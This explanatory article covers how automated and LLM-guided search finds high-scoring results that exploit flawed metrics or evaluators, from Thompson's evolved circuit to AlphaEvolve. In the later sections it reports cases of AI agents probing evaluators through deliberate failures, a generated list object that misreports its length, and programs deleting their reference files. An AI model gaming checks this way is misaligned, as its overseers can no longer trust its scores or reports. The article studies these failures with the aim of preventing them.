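# Unintended high-scoring results of automated search, and whether fitness metrics measure what is wanted

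## What is automated search against a score, and what counts as an unintended result?

Automated search is a design method in which a computer produces many versions of something (a circuit, a program, a group of software settings, a recipe for training a neural network), scores each one and keeps the best. Engineers use it when they can recognise a good design more easily than they can produce one. It regularly returns designs that nobody had thought of. Some are real advances, but others score well because of chance or a fault in the scoring, and whoever runs the search has to find out which kind they have.

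### The loop

1. Someone defines the *search space*: the set of all candidates the search is able to produce. A *candidate* is one item in it, such as one circuit or one program. The space nearly always contains things its designers never pictured. "All Python programs under 500 lines" takes in programs that crash and programs that do nothing.
2. A generator proposes a candidate from the space.
3. An *evaluator* examines the candidate and returns a number, the *fitness metric*. The evaluator may be a test suite, a simulator, a physical measurement, a trained model or a person.
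4. A selection rule keeps the candidates with high scores and drops the rest.
5. The loop goes back to step 2, usually with the survivors as raw material, until the budget runs out. The highest scorer is the result.

If f(x) is the score of candidate x, the best score after t candidates is M(t) = max{f(x₁), …, f(xₜ)}. M(t) can never fall, so a graph of best score against time climbs or stays flat whatever happens to the designs' true quality. People also run the loop several times from different starting points and keep the best result overall. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, made 40 runs of 200 steps for each method and task, so each reported winner was the best of about 8,000 programs. The number of candidates the winner is chosen from is a simple measure of *search pressure*, meaning how strongly the search selects for score.

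### Five ways to propose a candidate

Methods of search differ mostly in step 2.

Random search draws each candidate without using earlier scores, which makes it the natural baseline for methods that do use them. To tune a training run, for example, it picks a learning rate and a batch size at random, trains, records the result and picks again.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes evolutionary algorithms as a combination of replication, variation and selection. The program copies a data structure, changes parts of it at random and selects the better copies to reproduce. In the paper's example of a walking robot, the fitness metric is the distance a robot covers before it falls, and the controllers of the robots that walk farthest become the parents of the next generation.

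Bayesian optimisation is useful when each evaluation takes a long time, such as a day of training. It fits a *surrogate model* to the scores collected so far. This model predicts the score of an untried candidate and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A common rule is to evaluate next the candidate x with the largest expected improvement, E[max(0, f(x) − f*)], where f* is the best score so far. A candidate can be chosen because its predicted score is high or because that prediction is very uncertain.

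In LLM-guided program search, a large language model writes the candidate programs. It edits a high-scoring program or combines ideas from two or more, and *EvoMaestro* (2026) contrasts these deliberate edits with the random changes of classical evolution. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions this way, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve extended the method to algorithms and hardware kernels. It is less clear how much the evolutionary part contributes. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three evolutionary methods with a model that wrote programs from the task description, without access to earlier attempts. One evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as one independent attempt, because the prompt includes the current program and part of the archive.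 When both used the same number of tokens, evolution won by 5% or less on 12 of 15 pairings of method and task. On the other three, all on the same geometry problem, it won by 23 to 28%. The comparison stopped while evolution's scores were still rising, so these margins are probably underestimates.

AI research agents have the most freedom. An agent can form a hypothesis, write an analysis script and run its own experiment before it submits anything. The agents in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) design and run experiments across a whole search. Agents can also experiment on the evaluator. An audit of 90 runs found two in which agents wrote programs that deliberately failed an evaluation so that the error message would return computed values. Neither run recovered any of the hidden test data.

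### Goal, metric and evaluator

In all of these methods, the selection step uses only a number, the *fitness metric*, which is produced by the *evaluator*. The metric stands in for the *intended goal*, which is what the people running the search want.

Suppose a delivery company wants all its parcels to arrive soon, and searches for a route planner with the lowest average delivery time, counting only delivered parcels. Of its ten parcels, eight go to addresses in town and take 20 minutes each, and two go to distant villages and take 120 minutes each, so the average is 40 minutes. A planner that finds faster streets and cuts every town trip by a tenth lowers the average to 38.4 minutes. A planner that leaves the two village parcels in the depot lowers it to 20 minutes. The search will select the second planner, even though two customers never get their parcels.

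Here the metric is at fault because its formula leaves out undelivered parcels. A company could also have a sound formula but a bad evaluator. For example, if the simulator's map still shows a bridge that closed last year, the search will favour routes across it. The two faults need different repairs, because rewriting the formula would not correct the map.

Both faults occur in real searches. One task in *Evolution or Illusion?* was to order 100 transactions so that the whole workload finished as early as possible. The score was 10⁶/(1 + makespan), where makespan is the time the schedule takes. The evaluator checked that the transactions in a program's list were validly ordered, but not that all 100 were included. The top program scheduled one transaction in each workload and skipped the other 99. Its makespan was 46 and its score was 21,277, about four times the best earlier result. On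 another task, planning data broadcasts between cloud sites at the lowest transfer cost, the metric was reasonable but the simulator was faulty. Oved and colleagues found in their study of token costs that the simulator took the price of each network link from the submitted plan, so it calculated only a fraction of the true cost of some plans.

### Three reasons for a surprising high score

An unintended result, in the broad sense, is a high-scoring candidate that the people running the search did not specify or foresee. Lehman and colleagues similarly define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and point out that it is subjective to the experimenter. They also warn that once someone has explained a strange result, readers tend to overrate how predictable it was. An unintended result in this sense may be good or bad, and a surprising score can have three quite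 different causes.

The candidate may achieve the goal in a way nobody foresaw. The best-known example comes from reinforcement learning, where a single system learns from reward, but it still illustrates the point. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line against the champion Lee Sedol, although players learn as children that the move belongs on the third or fourth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind recalls that players thought the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and such moves are now part of ordinary Go knowledge.

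The candidate may instead be an *exploit*, meaning that a gap in the metric or the evaluator lets it score highly without achieving the goal. Examples are the planner that abandons parcels and the scheduler that skips 99 transactions.

A high score may also come from a lucky measurement. The transaction evaluator drew one random workload for each evaluation, so a mediocre program given an easy workload could outscore a better one given a hard workload. Oved and colleagues therefore remeasured each run's best program before comparing methods. Luck is not one of the four categories into which Lehman and colleagues sort their anecdotes, perhaps because lucky scores make uninteresting anecdotes. It may still be the most common of the three causes, because any noisy evaluator produces lucky scores, and picking the maximum of many noisy scores favours them (the "winner's curse").

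A rough way to put this together is

score = quality + gap + noise,

where "quality" is how far the candidate achieves the goal, "gap" is what it gains from faults in the metric or evaluator, and "noise" is the luck of the measurement. The search sees only the sum. If a new planner brings the average from 40 minutes down to 36, the four minutes could be better routing, a parcel left behind or a quiet day in the traffic simulator. They could also be a bit of each, as real winners often are.

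### Why the score cannot settle it

An exploit can produce an absurdly high score or one that looks like ordinary progress. *Harmony Harness* (2026), on the automatic improvement of the software around AI agents, reports a search that reached a perfect 100 on 30 security tasks where the starting version scored 46.7, but the perfect score was an artefact. In the transaction results, a second method's best program scored a less suspicious 4,973, about 13% above the 4,386 of the third method's best. It had dropped about 45 of the 100 transactions in one workload, though it completed two other workloads properly. The only method whose best program placed every transaction came last of the three. When Oved and colleagues later counted only programs that placed every transaction, the leading method's advantage over independent sampling fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

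A plausible score alone does not show that a program does what was wanted. On a signal-processing task in *AgentDiscover* (2026), a candidate that returned only two samples scored 0.9259 because nothing enforced the required output length. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) compares two programs, one from a search with access to the evaluator's details and one from a search without it. The first sorted its inputs into the evaluator's five fixed families and applied a separately tuned procedure to each. It scored 0.809, against 0.719 for the second, but on an unfamiliar kind of input it scored 0.688, against 0.730. This shows that the higher-scoring program can be the worse one, but the two programs were hand-picked from different methods, so they do not indicate how often such reversals happen.

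Further evidence is needed, and the kind depends on the suspected cause. Measuring the winner again can show whether its score was luck, but it won't reveal an exploit, which will score just as well the second time. When Oved and colleagues re-ran the underpriced broadcast plans, the simulator reproduced the false prices, and only a comparison with the real network exposed them. Reading the candidate helps, though strangeness is a poor guide, as the reaction to AlphaGo's move shows. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), which examines the recorded histories of such searches edit by edit, also concludes that final scores alone do not explain progress.

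### Goodhart's law

People usually cite Goodhart's law to describe this problem. The law comes from monetary policy, where its original meaning was narrower than the popular one.

In 1970, the economist Charles Goodhart and his colleagues at the Bank of England found a fairly stable statistical relationship between the amount of money people held and variables such as incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the finding as one argument for ending direct controls on bank lending, because a stable relationship would mean that interest rates were enough to steer the money supply. The controls ended in 1971. Goodhart (1997) writes in *Whither Now?* that bank lending and broad money then grew far faster than the relationship predicted, and that it broke down within a couple of years. Critics blamed lax policy, but he attributes much of the breakdown to the change of regime itself, which encouraged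 banks to compete for deposits by offering much better interest rates. He also noticed that similar relationships were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst breakdown almost always affected the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. This led him to write what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in 1975.

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) quotes the law's usual wording, that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The pressure comes from a policy-maker trying to use the pattern to control an outcome. In Steele's example, sales of wedding rings may predict births a year or so later, but if a government restricts ring sales to slow population growth, couples will marry without rings. The original correlation need not be spurious, but it depends on the custom of buying rings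 to marry, which the policy disrupts.

The popular version came later. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". McIntyre (2000) traces the line from Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her *'Improving ratings'* (1997) examined the auditing of British universities. Strathern wrote the version most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

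Goodhart's adage describes the delivery planner but does not explain it. In Goodhart's case, banks and borrowers changed what they did when the rules changed, whereas a circuit does not behave differently because an engineer has started to score it. A search goes wrong when selection picks out, from thousands of candidates, the ones whose scores overstate their quality, whether because of a loophole or noise. The adage covers all of these cases, so an engineer cannot use it to decide whether to close a loophole or repeat a measurement.

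The popular version is also too strong if taken literally. Winning remained a good measure of Go strength after AlphaGo's training made it the target. On the geometry problem where evolution kept its lead of 23 to 28%, the evaluator validated every output, and the search seems to have raised the score by finding better constructions. Whether a metric remains good once it becomes a target depends on the size of the gap, the noise and the search pressure. The adage doesn't quantify these factors, but later, formal versions of the law are attempts to do so.

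## How does search find solutions that nobody designed?

An engineer who designs a circuit on paper rules out most possible circuits before starting. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) explains why. Predicting what an arbitrary circuit will do would require equations for the electrical and electromagnetic interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it. This is impractical, so designers split the system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how those parts affect one another, and repeat the process at larger scales. Rules such as making every component wait for a shared clock exist largely to keep the problem manageable.

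A search that tests each candidate by running it does not have to predict how the candidate will behave, so it can do without design rules that make behaviour predictable. It keeps a circuit that scores well even if nobody could have foreseen the score. That score depends on the candidate and on everything else that affects the evaluation, such as the temperature of the room, the particular chip, the machines switched on nearby and the length of the measurement. The people running the search choose the range of possible candidates, but they rarely list all of these other conditions. Selection favours any candidate that scores better because of one of them, whether or not anyone thought of it.

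A search space may also contain far more solutions of one kind than of another. Lehman and colleagues describe how Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. In the textbook design, each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and the robot steers towards the light with small corrections. The evolved robots often spun in loops that drifted towards the light, and some reversed into it. Spinning controllers fill a very large part of the search space, but the textbook controller needs a delicate balance of connection strengths and fills a tiny part. A search that varies its candidates at random is likely to reach the common solution first. The spinning controllers also still worked at high motor speeds, coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often.

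### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

Thompson's experiment used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a computer can rearrange by writing to its memory. He used a corner of 10 × 10 cells, each able to perform a simple logical operation and pass signals to its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits described each arrangement, so there were 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible strings. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding the output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson did not provide a clock, which would have made this easy. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds, and many people thought the task was impossible.

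The evolutionary algorithm kept a population of 50 circuits. It loaded each circuit onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage during each burst. The fitness metric was

F = (1/10) |k₁ΣI₁ − k₂ΣI₁₀|,

where ΣI₁ and ΣI₁₀ are the total outputs during the 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. A circuit scored well if its output was high for one tone and low for the other, whichever way round. The constants k₁ and k₂ closed a loophole. Without them, a circuit that simply connected its input to its output earned some credit, because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, and the search could not get past these useless circuits. Thompson set the constants so that such circuits scored zero.

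Thompson also had to make the metric sensitive to slight progress, so that the search could advance in small steps. Earlier experiments, which scored only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, had failed. The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts and scored just above zero because of noise. After 220 generations the best circuit was roughly copying its input, and by generation 2,550 it was producing waveforms that he says would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last unwanted spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. The run of 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 evaluations at five seconds each, took two to three weeks.

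The final circuit used only 32 of the 100 cells. Thompson identified them by fixing the outputs of cells at 0 or 1, one after another, and leaving each one fixed if performance did not suffer. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of these in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a slight delay. Fixing another, at the bottom right, severely disrupted the circuit, although no other cell took its result as an input. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

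The chip's makers intended its logic gates to be used as two-state switches, but each gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly. The evolved circuit depended on how the gates behave between those two states. Bird and Layzell (2002) suggest in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the circuit kept time using parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of wires and components to store a small electrical charge.

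Retellings tend to exaggerate how fragile the circuit was. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only in the temperature conditions of the laboratory. In Thompson's own measurements, it worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that had occurred during evolution. When he heated the chip to 43.0°C and cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the two tones flickered to the wrong value a small fraction of the time at each extreme. When he moved the circuit to a different region of the same chip, its fitness fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

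### An oscillator that was a radio

Paul Layzell also evolved circuits in real hardware, but some that scored well did not do the task. He plugged ten transistors into a board of programmable switches and used the search to design a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates its own repeating signal. Engineers normally time an oscillator with a capacitor. Large capacitors are hard to build into chips, so Layzell wanted a circuit that worked without one.

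A random network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate. In preliminary experiments Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, which gave the search nothing to build on. He therefore decided to reward a strong output of any kind, even noise. The final metric had three criteria: the amplitude of the output, how close its frequency was to 25 kHz and how steady that frequency was. Bird and Layzell combine them as

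F = a + k (f_min / f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|) if f > 60 Hz, and F = a otherwise,

where a is the amplitude, f is the average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and k is a constant. The 60 Hz limit prevented the metric from crediting a circuit for the hum of the British mains supply, which is at 50 Hz. So Layzell had already thought of one signal that a circuit might pick up from the room.

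The equipment sampled each output 20 times, 100 microseconds apart, so the whole measurement covered two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of 25 kHz and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They appeared to be amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and these signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score.

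A radio needs an aerial, and nobody had supplied one, so the circuits used the metal tracks of the printed circuit board, connected to an open switch with an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the circuits, the output voltage also rose when someone brought a hand close, and it stayed high until the person moved away or was earthed. Layzell had supplied ten transistors as building blocks for the search, but the switches and the board were also part of the physical circuit.

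The search needed the reward for amplitude to get started, but this also rewarded a circuit that amplified an outside signal. The measurement was then too short to show the fluctuations. A longer one would have revealed them but slowed the search. Loading a circuit, letting it settle and measuring it took about eight milliseconds, so a one-second measurement would have made each evaluation more than a hundred times as long. It still would not have excluded a circuit that picked up a steady transmitter, because the metric did not depend on where the signal came from. Shielding the board from radio waves would have prevented this.

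The radio was an exploit if judged as an oscillator, but Bird and Layzell count it as a success because they were interested in how new senses evolve. They know of only one earlier device that acquired a sense in a comparable way, an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. It grew metal threads in a dish of solution and learned in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. They argue that a simulation cannot practically produce a new sense, because its programmer must decide beforehand which features of the surroundings can affect the simulated device. This limits what a simulated search can discover, but it does not make the search safe, because the search can still exploit the simulator's errors, which are especially hard to list when the simulator is a trained model.

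### Surprises that met the goal

NASA's evolved antenna shows that a search run in simulation can produce working hardware. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes the design of antennas for the three small satellites of NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, launched in March 2006. The team ran two evolutionary algorithms, which represented the antenna's shape differently and used different fitness metrics. SpaceNews quotes Jason Lohn, one of the scientists, as saying that they told the program what performance they wanted and the computer kept the designs that came closest. The first design took about ten hours of computing.

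The team built the best antenna from each algorithm, but the mission's requirements changed while the two antennas were going through flight-qualification tests. The engineers altered the algorithms, mostly the fitness metrics, and searched again instead of reworking the old designs by hand. Within a month they had built and tested prototypes of two new antennas. One of these designs flew, becoming the first computer-evolved hardware in space. The case for using it rested on tests of physical antennas as well as its high simulated score.

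Lehman and colleagues describe a stranger example, involving a six-legged robot. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted the robot to adapt within two minutes to a broken leg or motor. They first used a simulator to build a large collection of ways of walking that the damaged robot could choose from. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible designs into a grid of types and keeps the best design of each type. Here, the types depended on the fraction of time each of the six feet touched the ground, and the score within each type was walking speed.

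One square of the grid required a gait in which none of the robot's six feet ever touched the ground. The team assumed that the square would stay empty, but the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. No rule required the robot to stay upright. The gait served the purpose of the search because it was a reasonable addition to the collection for a robot that might lose the use of its feet. It would have been an exploit if the search had been for a robot to carry a tray of glasses.

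Experimenters can also mistake a good solution for a fault. Babak Hodjat tested a distributed evolutionary system on a multiplexer problem. A multiplexer selects one of several input signals and passes it on. The system returned a program that seemed to have too few rules to do the job, so the experimenters suspected an error in the scoring. They tested the program on every possible input, and it was right every time. Such a test is feasible for a small multiplexer. One with three selection bits and eight data bits, for example, has only 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible inputs. The program needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system's logic engine evaluated them. It might have failed on an engine that used a different order.

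### Mathematical discoveries by program search

LLM-guided program search has had some of its clearest successes in areas of mathematics where a computer can check the goal itself with certainty. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists FunSearch as one of the first systems based on language models to produce results on open problems. FunSearch evolved programs that construct cap sets, some of which beat the best known bounds. A cap set is a set of points, each with coordinates of 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line (including lines that wrap round from 2 to 0). Any two points determine the one point that would complete their line, so a checker can verify a cap set, whatever program produced it, by confirming that this third point is absent for every pair (124,750 pairs for 500 points).

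FunSearch also improved the rules of thumb for bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few containers as possible. Unlike a cap set, which is a finished object, a packing rule has to work on new items, and a good score on one collection of items does not show how well the rule will do on another.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The school method uses 64 multiplications of individual entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 49 for the 4 × 4 case. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve searched for programs that would find the numbers that make up such a method, whereas an earlier system, AlphaTensor, searched for the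 numbers directly. Across 54 sizes of matrix, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on 38, improved on it on 14, and fell short on two.

Each of the 48 steps multiplies a weighted sum of the first matrix's entries by a weighted sum of the second's, and the entries of the answer are weighted sums of these products. If step r uses the weights u_r, v_r and w_r, the method is correct when

Σᵣ u_r(a) v_r(b) w_r(c) = T(a, b, c)

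for every entry a of the first matrix, b of the second and c of the answer, where T is 1 if the product of a and b belongs in c and 0 otherwise. With 16 entries in each matrix, this gives 4,096 equations. A computer can check all of them exactly, and a method that satisfies them works for every pair of matrices. In every product, the sum from the first matrix stays on the left, so the method never assumes that ab equals ba. It therefore still works when the entries are themselves matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. Repeating it on ever larger blocks takes a number of operations proportional to about N^2.792 for N × N matrices, compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's method.

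The record of 48 multiplications appears to stand in 2026. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (February 2026) gives 48 as the best known upper bound and 34 as the best lower bound, so a method with fewer multiplications may still exist. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed the need for complex numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (September 2026) gives a version for any number system that allows division by 2.

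That version needs 204 other operations besides the 48 multiplications, and these also affect a program's speed, as does the time spent moving data. On a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, five rounds of the new method use about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, but the program does not necessarily run 10% faster. The proof establishes how many multiplications the method needs, but its speed on a particular computer has to be measured.

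In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, including bounds for the finite field Kakeya problem, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. Some of the known constructions may have been in the language model's training data, so the rediscoveries are weaker evidence of invention than the improvements.

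Georgiev and colleagues present AlphaEvolve as a tool for problems whose main aim is to construct an object with good numerical properties, not as a general solver of mathematical problems. Zarankiewicz's problem, for example, is to find the largest number of ones a grid of zeros and ones can contain without certain forbidden blocks of ones. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) reports new bounds from a similar search. A valid grid proves that its number of ones is achievable, but not that it is the maximum.

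Such a record is also easier to trust if the checker is exact. Whole numbers allow exact checks, but many problems in geometry and analysis involve quantities that a computer stores as rounded decimals. The checker then has to tolerate small errors, and a search can exploit that tolerance. Suppose the task is to lay as many one-metre rods as possible end to end on a shelf 99.5 metres long. The right answer is 99. If the checker ignores overlaps of up to one centimetre, 100 rods will pass, because the 99 overlaps shorten the row to 99.01 metres.

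A conservative checker could instead require a one-centimetre gap between rods. Small errors would then be much less likely to create a false record, but the checker would accept only 98 rods, since 99 rods with gaps need 99.98 metres. Exact arithmetic avoids both mistakes, but someone must first express the candidate in whole numbers or fractions. That effort is worthwhile when a search tests thousands of candidates, and AlphaEvolve's users have encountered exploits in their own projects. In the earlier formula, score = quality + gap + noise, an exact and complete check removes the gap and the noise for the claim it covers, so more searching cannot produce a false winner.

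### Telling a discovery from an exploit

Expert disbelief does not distinguish real solutions from results that only score well, as AlphaGo's move showed. Many people also doubted that Thompson's task was possible, and Dharna and colleagues mention computer-proposed physics experiments that researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. Checking the goal with a measurement that was not part of the score is more useful. An oscilloscope revealed Layzell's radios, and physical tests supported the choice of NASA's antenna.

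Such a check is not always independent of the circuit, because the measuring instrument can become part of it. In earlier experiments by Layzell, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as an electrical path to ground. The experimenters confirmed this explanation with a simulation in which the circuit worked with an ordinary resistance in place of the oscilloscope.

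A candidate can also pass an independent check and still be of little use elsewhere. Some of Layzell's real oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a nearby soldering iron. In a typical one, replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones shifted the frequency by as much as 30%. These circuits did oscillate at 25 kHz in the laboratory, so calling them exploits would be misleading. But they fail to meet the needs of a manufacturer, whose oscillators must work in other rooms and with other transistors. In the notation used above, the search had found a good x for one particular e.

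The relevant changes are those the finished design will meet in use. Thompson thought it unreasonable to expect his circuit to work outside the range of temperatures in which it had evolved. For a circuit that must work under a wider range of conditions, he proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages, and basing its score on its performance under all of these conditions. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would need ten times the hardware but no more time.

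Another option is to forbid unusual circuits from the start. Bird and Layzell point out that this makes the results easier to understand but gives up the possible advantages of unconventional designs. Thompson's proposal still allows such designs, and he thought there was good reason to expect it to favour circuits that generalise. He did not claim it was certain to work, because no set of test chips can cover every combination of conditions.

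## How can a candidate score highly without doing the task?

An exploit may depend on a gap in the metric, a fault in the evaluator's checks or arithmetic, or data the candidate can access. Whoever finds an exploit has to work out which of these allowed it before they can fix the problem.

### The metric leaves out part of the goal

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world with gravity and friction. He hoped they would develop limbs or crawl like snakes, and he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures instead evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, and some added a somersault to keep moving.

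Taller creatures scored higher because they moved farther when they fell. If a rigid pole of height h metres topples while its foot stays in place, its centre moves sideways by h/2, which over ten seconds gives an average speed of h/20 metres per second. A mutation that doubles the height doubles the score, whereas a useful leg needs several parts to work together. A real pole would fall in much the same way, so the fault lay in the metric, which omitted the requirement that a creature move by its own effort. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he rewarded any motion.

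A corrected metric can also be exploited. Peter Krcah bred similar creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground, so that a motionless tower would earn nothing. The search produced a long pole with a few heavy blocks at the top. The pole kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Some of these creatures scored nearly ten times as well as the earlier jumpers, and Krcah learned why only when he watched them. Either metric would have ranked short, squat creatures sensibly, but the search reached tall bodies whose scores had little to do with jumping.

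Limits on resources can fail in the same way. GenProg, an evolutionary system that repairs faulty programs, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. In one project, the researchers wanted to stop programs from running for ever, so they limited the processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept for ever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

### The evaluator does not enforce a requirement

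Sometimes everyone involved knows a requirement but nobody checks it. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order, but not that they were the numbers from the input. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because it has no numbers out of order. The people who wrote the tests had human programmers in mind, who would hardly need to be told that a sorted list should keep its contents.

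While a language model reads a long prompt, it stores data called keys and values for every token, and it consults this store (the KV cache) each time it generates another token. An eviction policy saves memory by discarding the stored data for the tokens that seem least useful. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system for LLM-guided program search, to look for such policies. Each candidate scored the tokens and returned the positions of the k tokens to keep. The fitness metric was the model's accuracy on a set of long-prompt tests after eviction.

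Two of four runs produced policies that kept the whole cache at a setting that should have discarded 88% of it. They scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model with the whole cache, so they seemed to save most of the memory with almost no loss of accuracy. The original program used a function that rearranges the positions so that the k best come last, then took the last k with the suffix `[-k:]`. The language model's edits had dropped that suffix, so the program returned every position. The evaluator measured accuracy but didn't count the tokens, so a policy could score highly by keeping everything.

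Poudel and colleagues added a check on the number of positions, restored the suffix in both programs and scored them again. One program's score fell to 68.2 and the other's to 27.0. Neither beat the best existing method in their comparison, which scored 70.6. They did not repeat the search, so their result does not show what it would have found with the check in place from the start.

Requirements are hardest to list when they seem too obvious to mention. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and supplied a well-tested model of the forces between them. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next result violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

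### The evaluator miscalculates

An evaluator can also measure the right quantities but calculate them incorrectly. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. A good controller had to keep the stress on the aircraft and the pilot low. Controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force too large for the memory reserved for it, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a landing with no stress.

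Simulators are usually most accurate for the kind of motion their programmers expected. Sims's simulator handled ordinary swimming well, but its errors built up when a body moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors added energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. In later work by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the simulator took larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved to have only a few cells, and the steps became so large that their undersides sank into the floor between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes moved them along the ground. To prevent this, Cheney's team raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

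### The test is predictable

A candidate may do well because the test contains a pattern that the real task does not. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn, during their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters changed which objects were food every generation so that evolution could not build in the answers, but they always alternated food and poison. Networks with almost no connections got high scores by ignoring the objects and reversing whatever they had done last. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

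Charles Ofria studied self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The test always supplied the same inputs, and programs evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs and copied quickly the rest of the time. Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, but programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally dropped the separate test and tracked replication rates in the normal environment, deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

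### The candidate supplies data that the evaluator trusts

The data-broadcast plans that set their own link prices are a simple case. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler one, from a study of 11 mathematicians who used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, but one participant reported that it had created a new type of list "in which it updated the meaning of length". In Python, a list object's own code determines its reported length, and a programmer can define an object that returns a false one. If the score depends on how many points a construction contains, such an object can report a thousand points while holding ten, without any change to the evaluator's code. A safer evaluator would accept only plain numbers, written to a file, and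 count them itself in a separate process.

Bäuerle and colleagues describe exploits as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. One participant said that when a run looked promising, often "it was cheating". They drew on interviews, messages and logs, and do not report what share of the experiments produced exploits. Bäuerle and colleagues work for the company that makes AlphaEvolve, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

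### The candidate interferes with the comparison

Many evaluators compare a candidate's output with a reference answer, which the candidate may be able to change. In another GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a target stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, though they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran. The test function gave full marks when it could not find a target, so from then on every program in the population received a perfect score, whatever its output.

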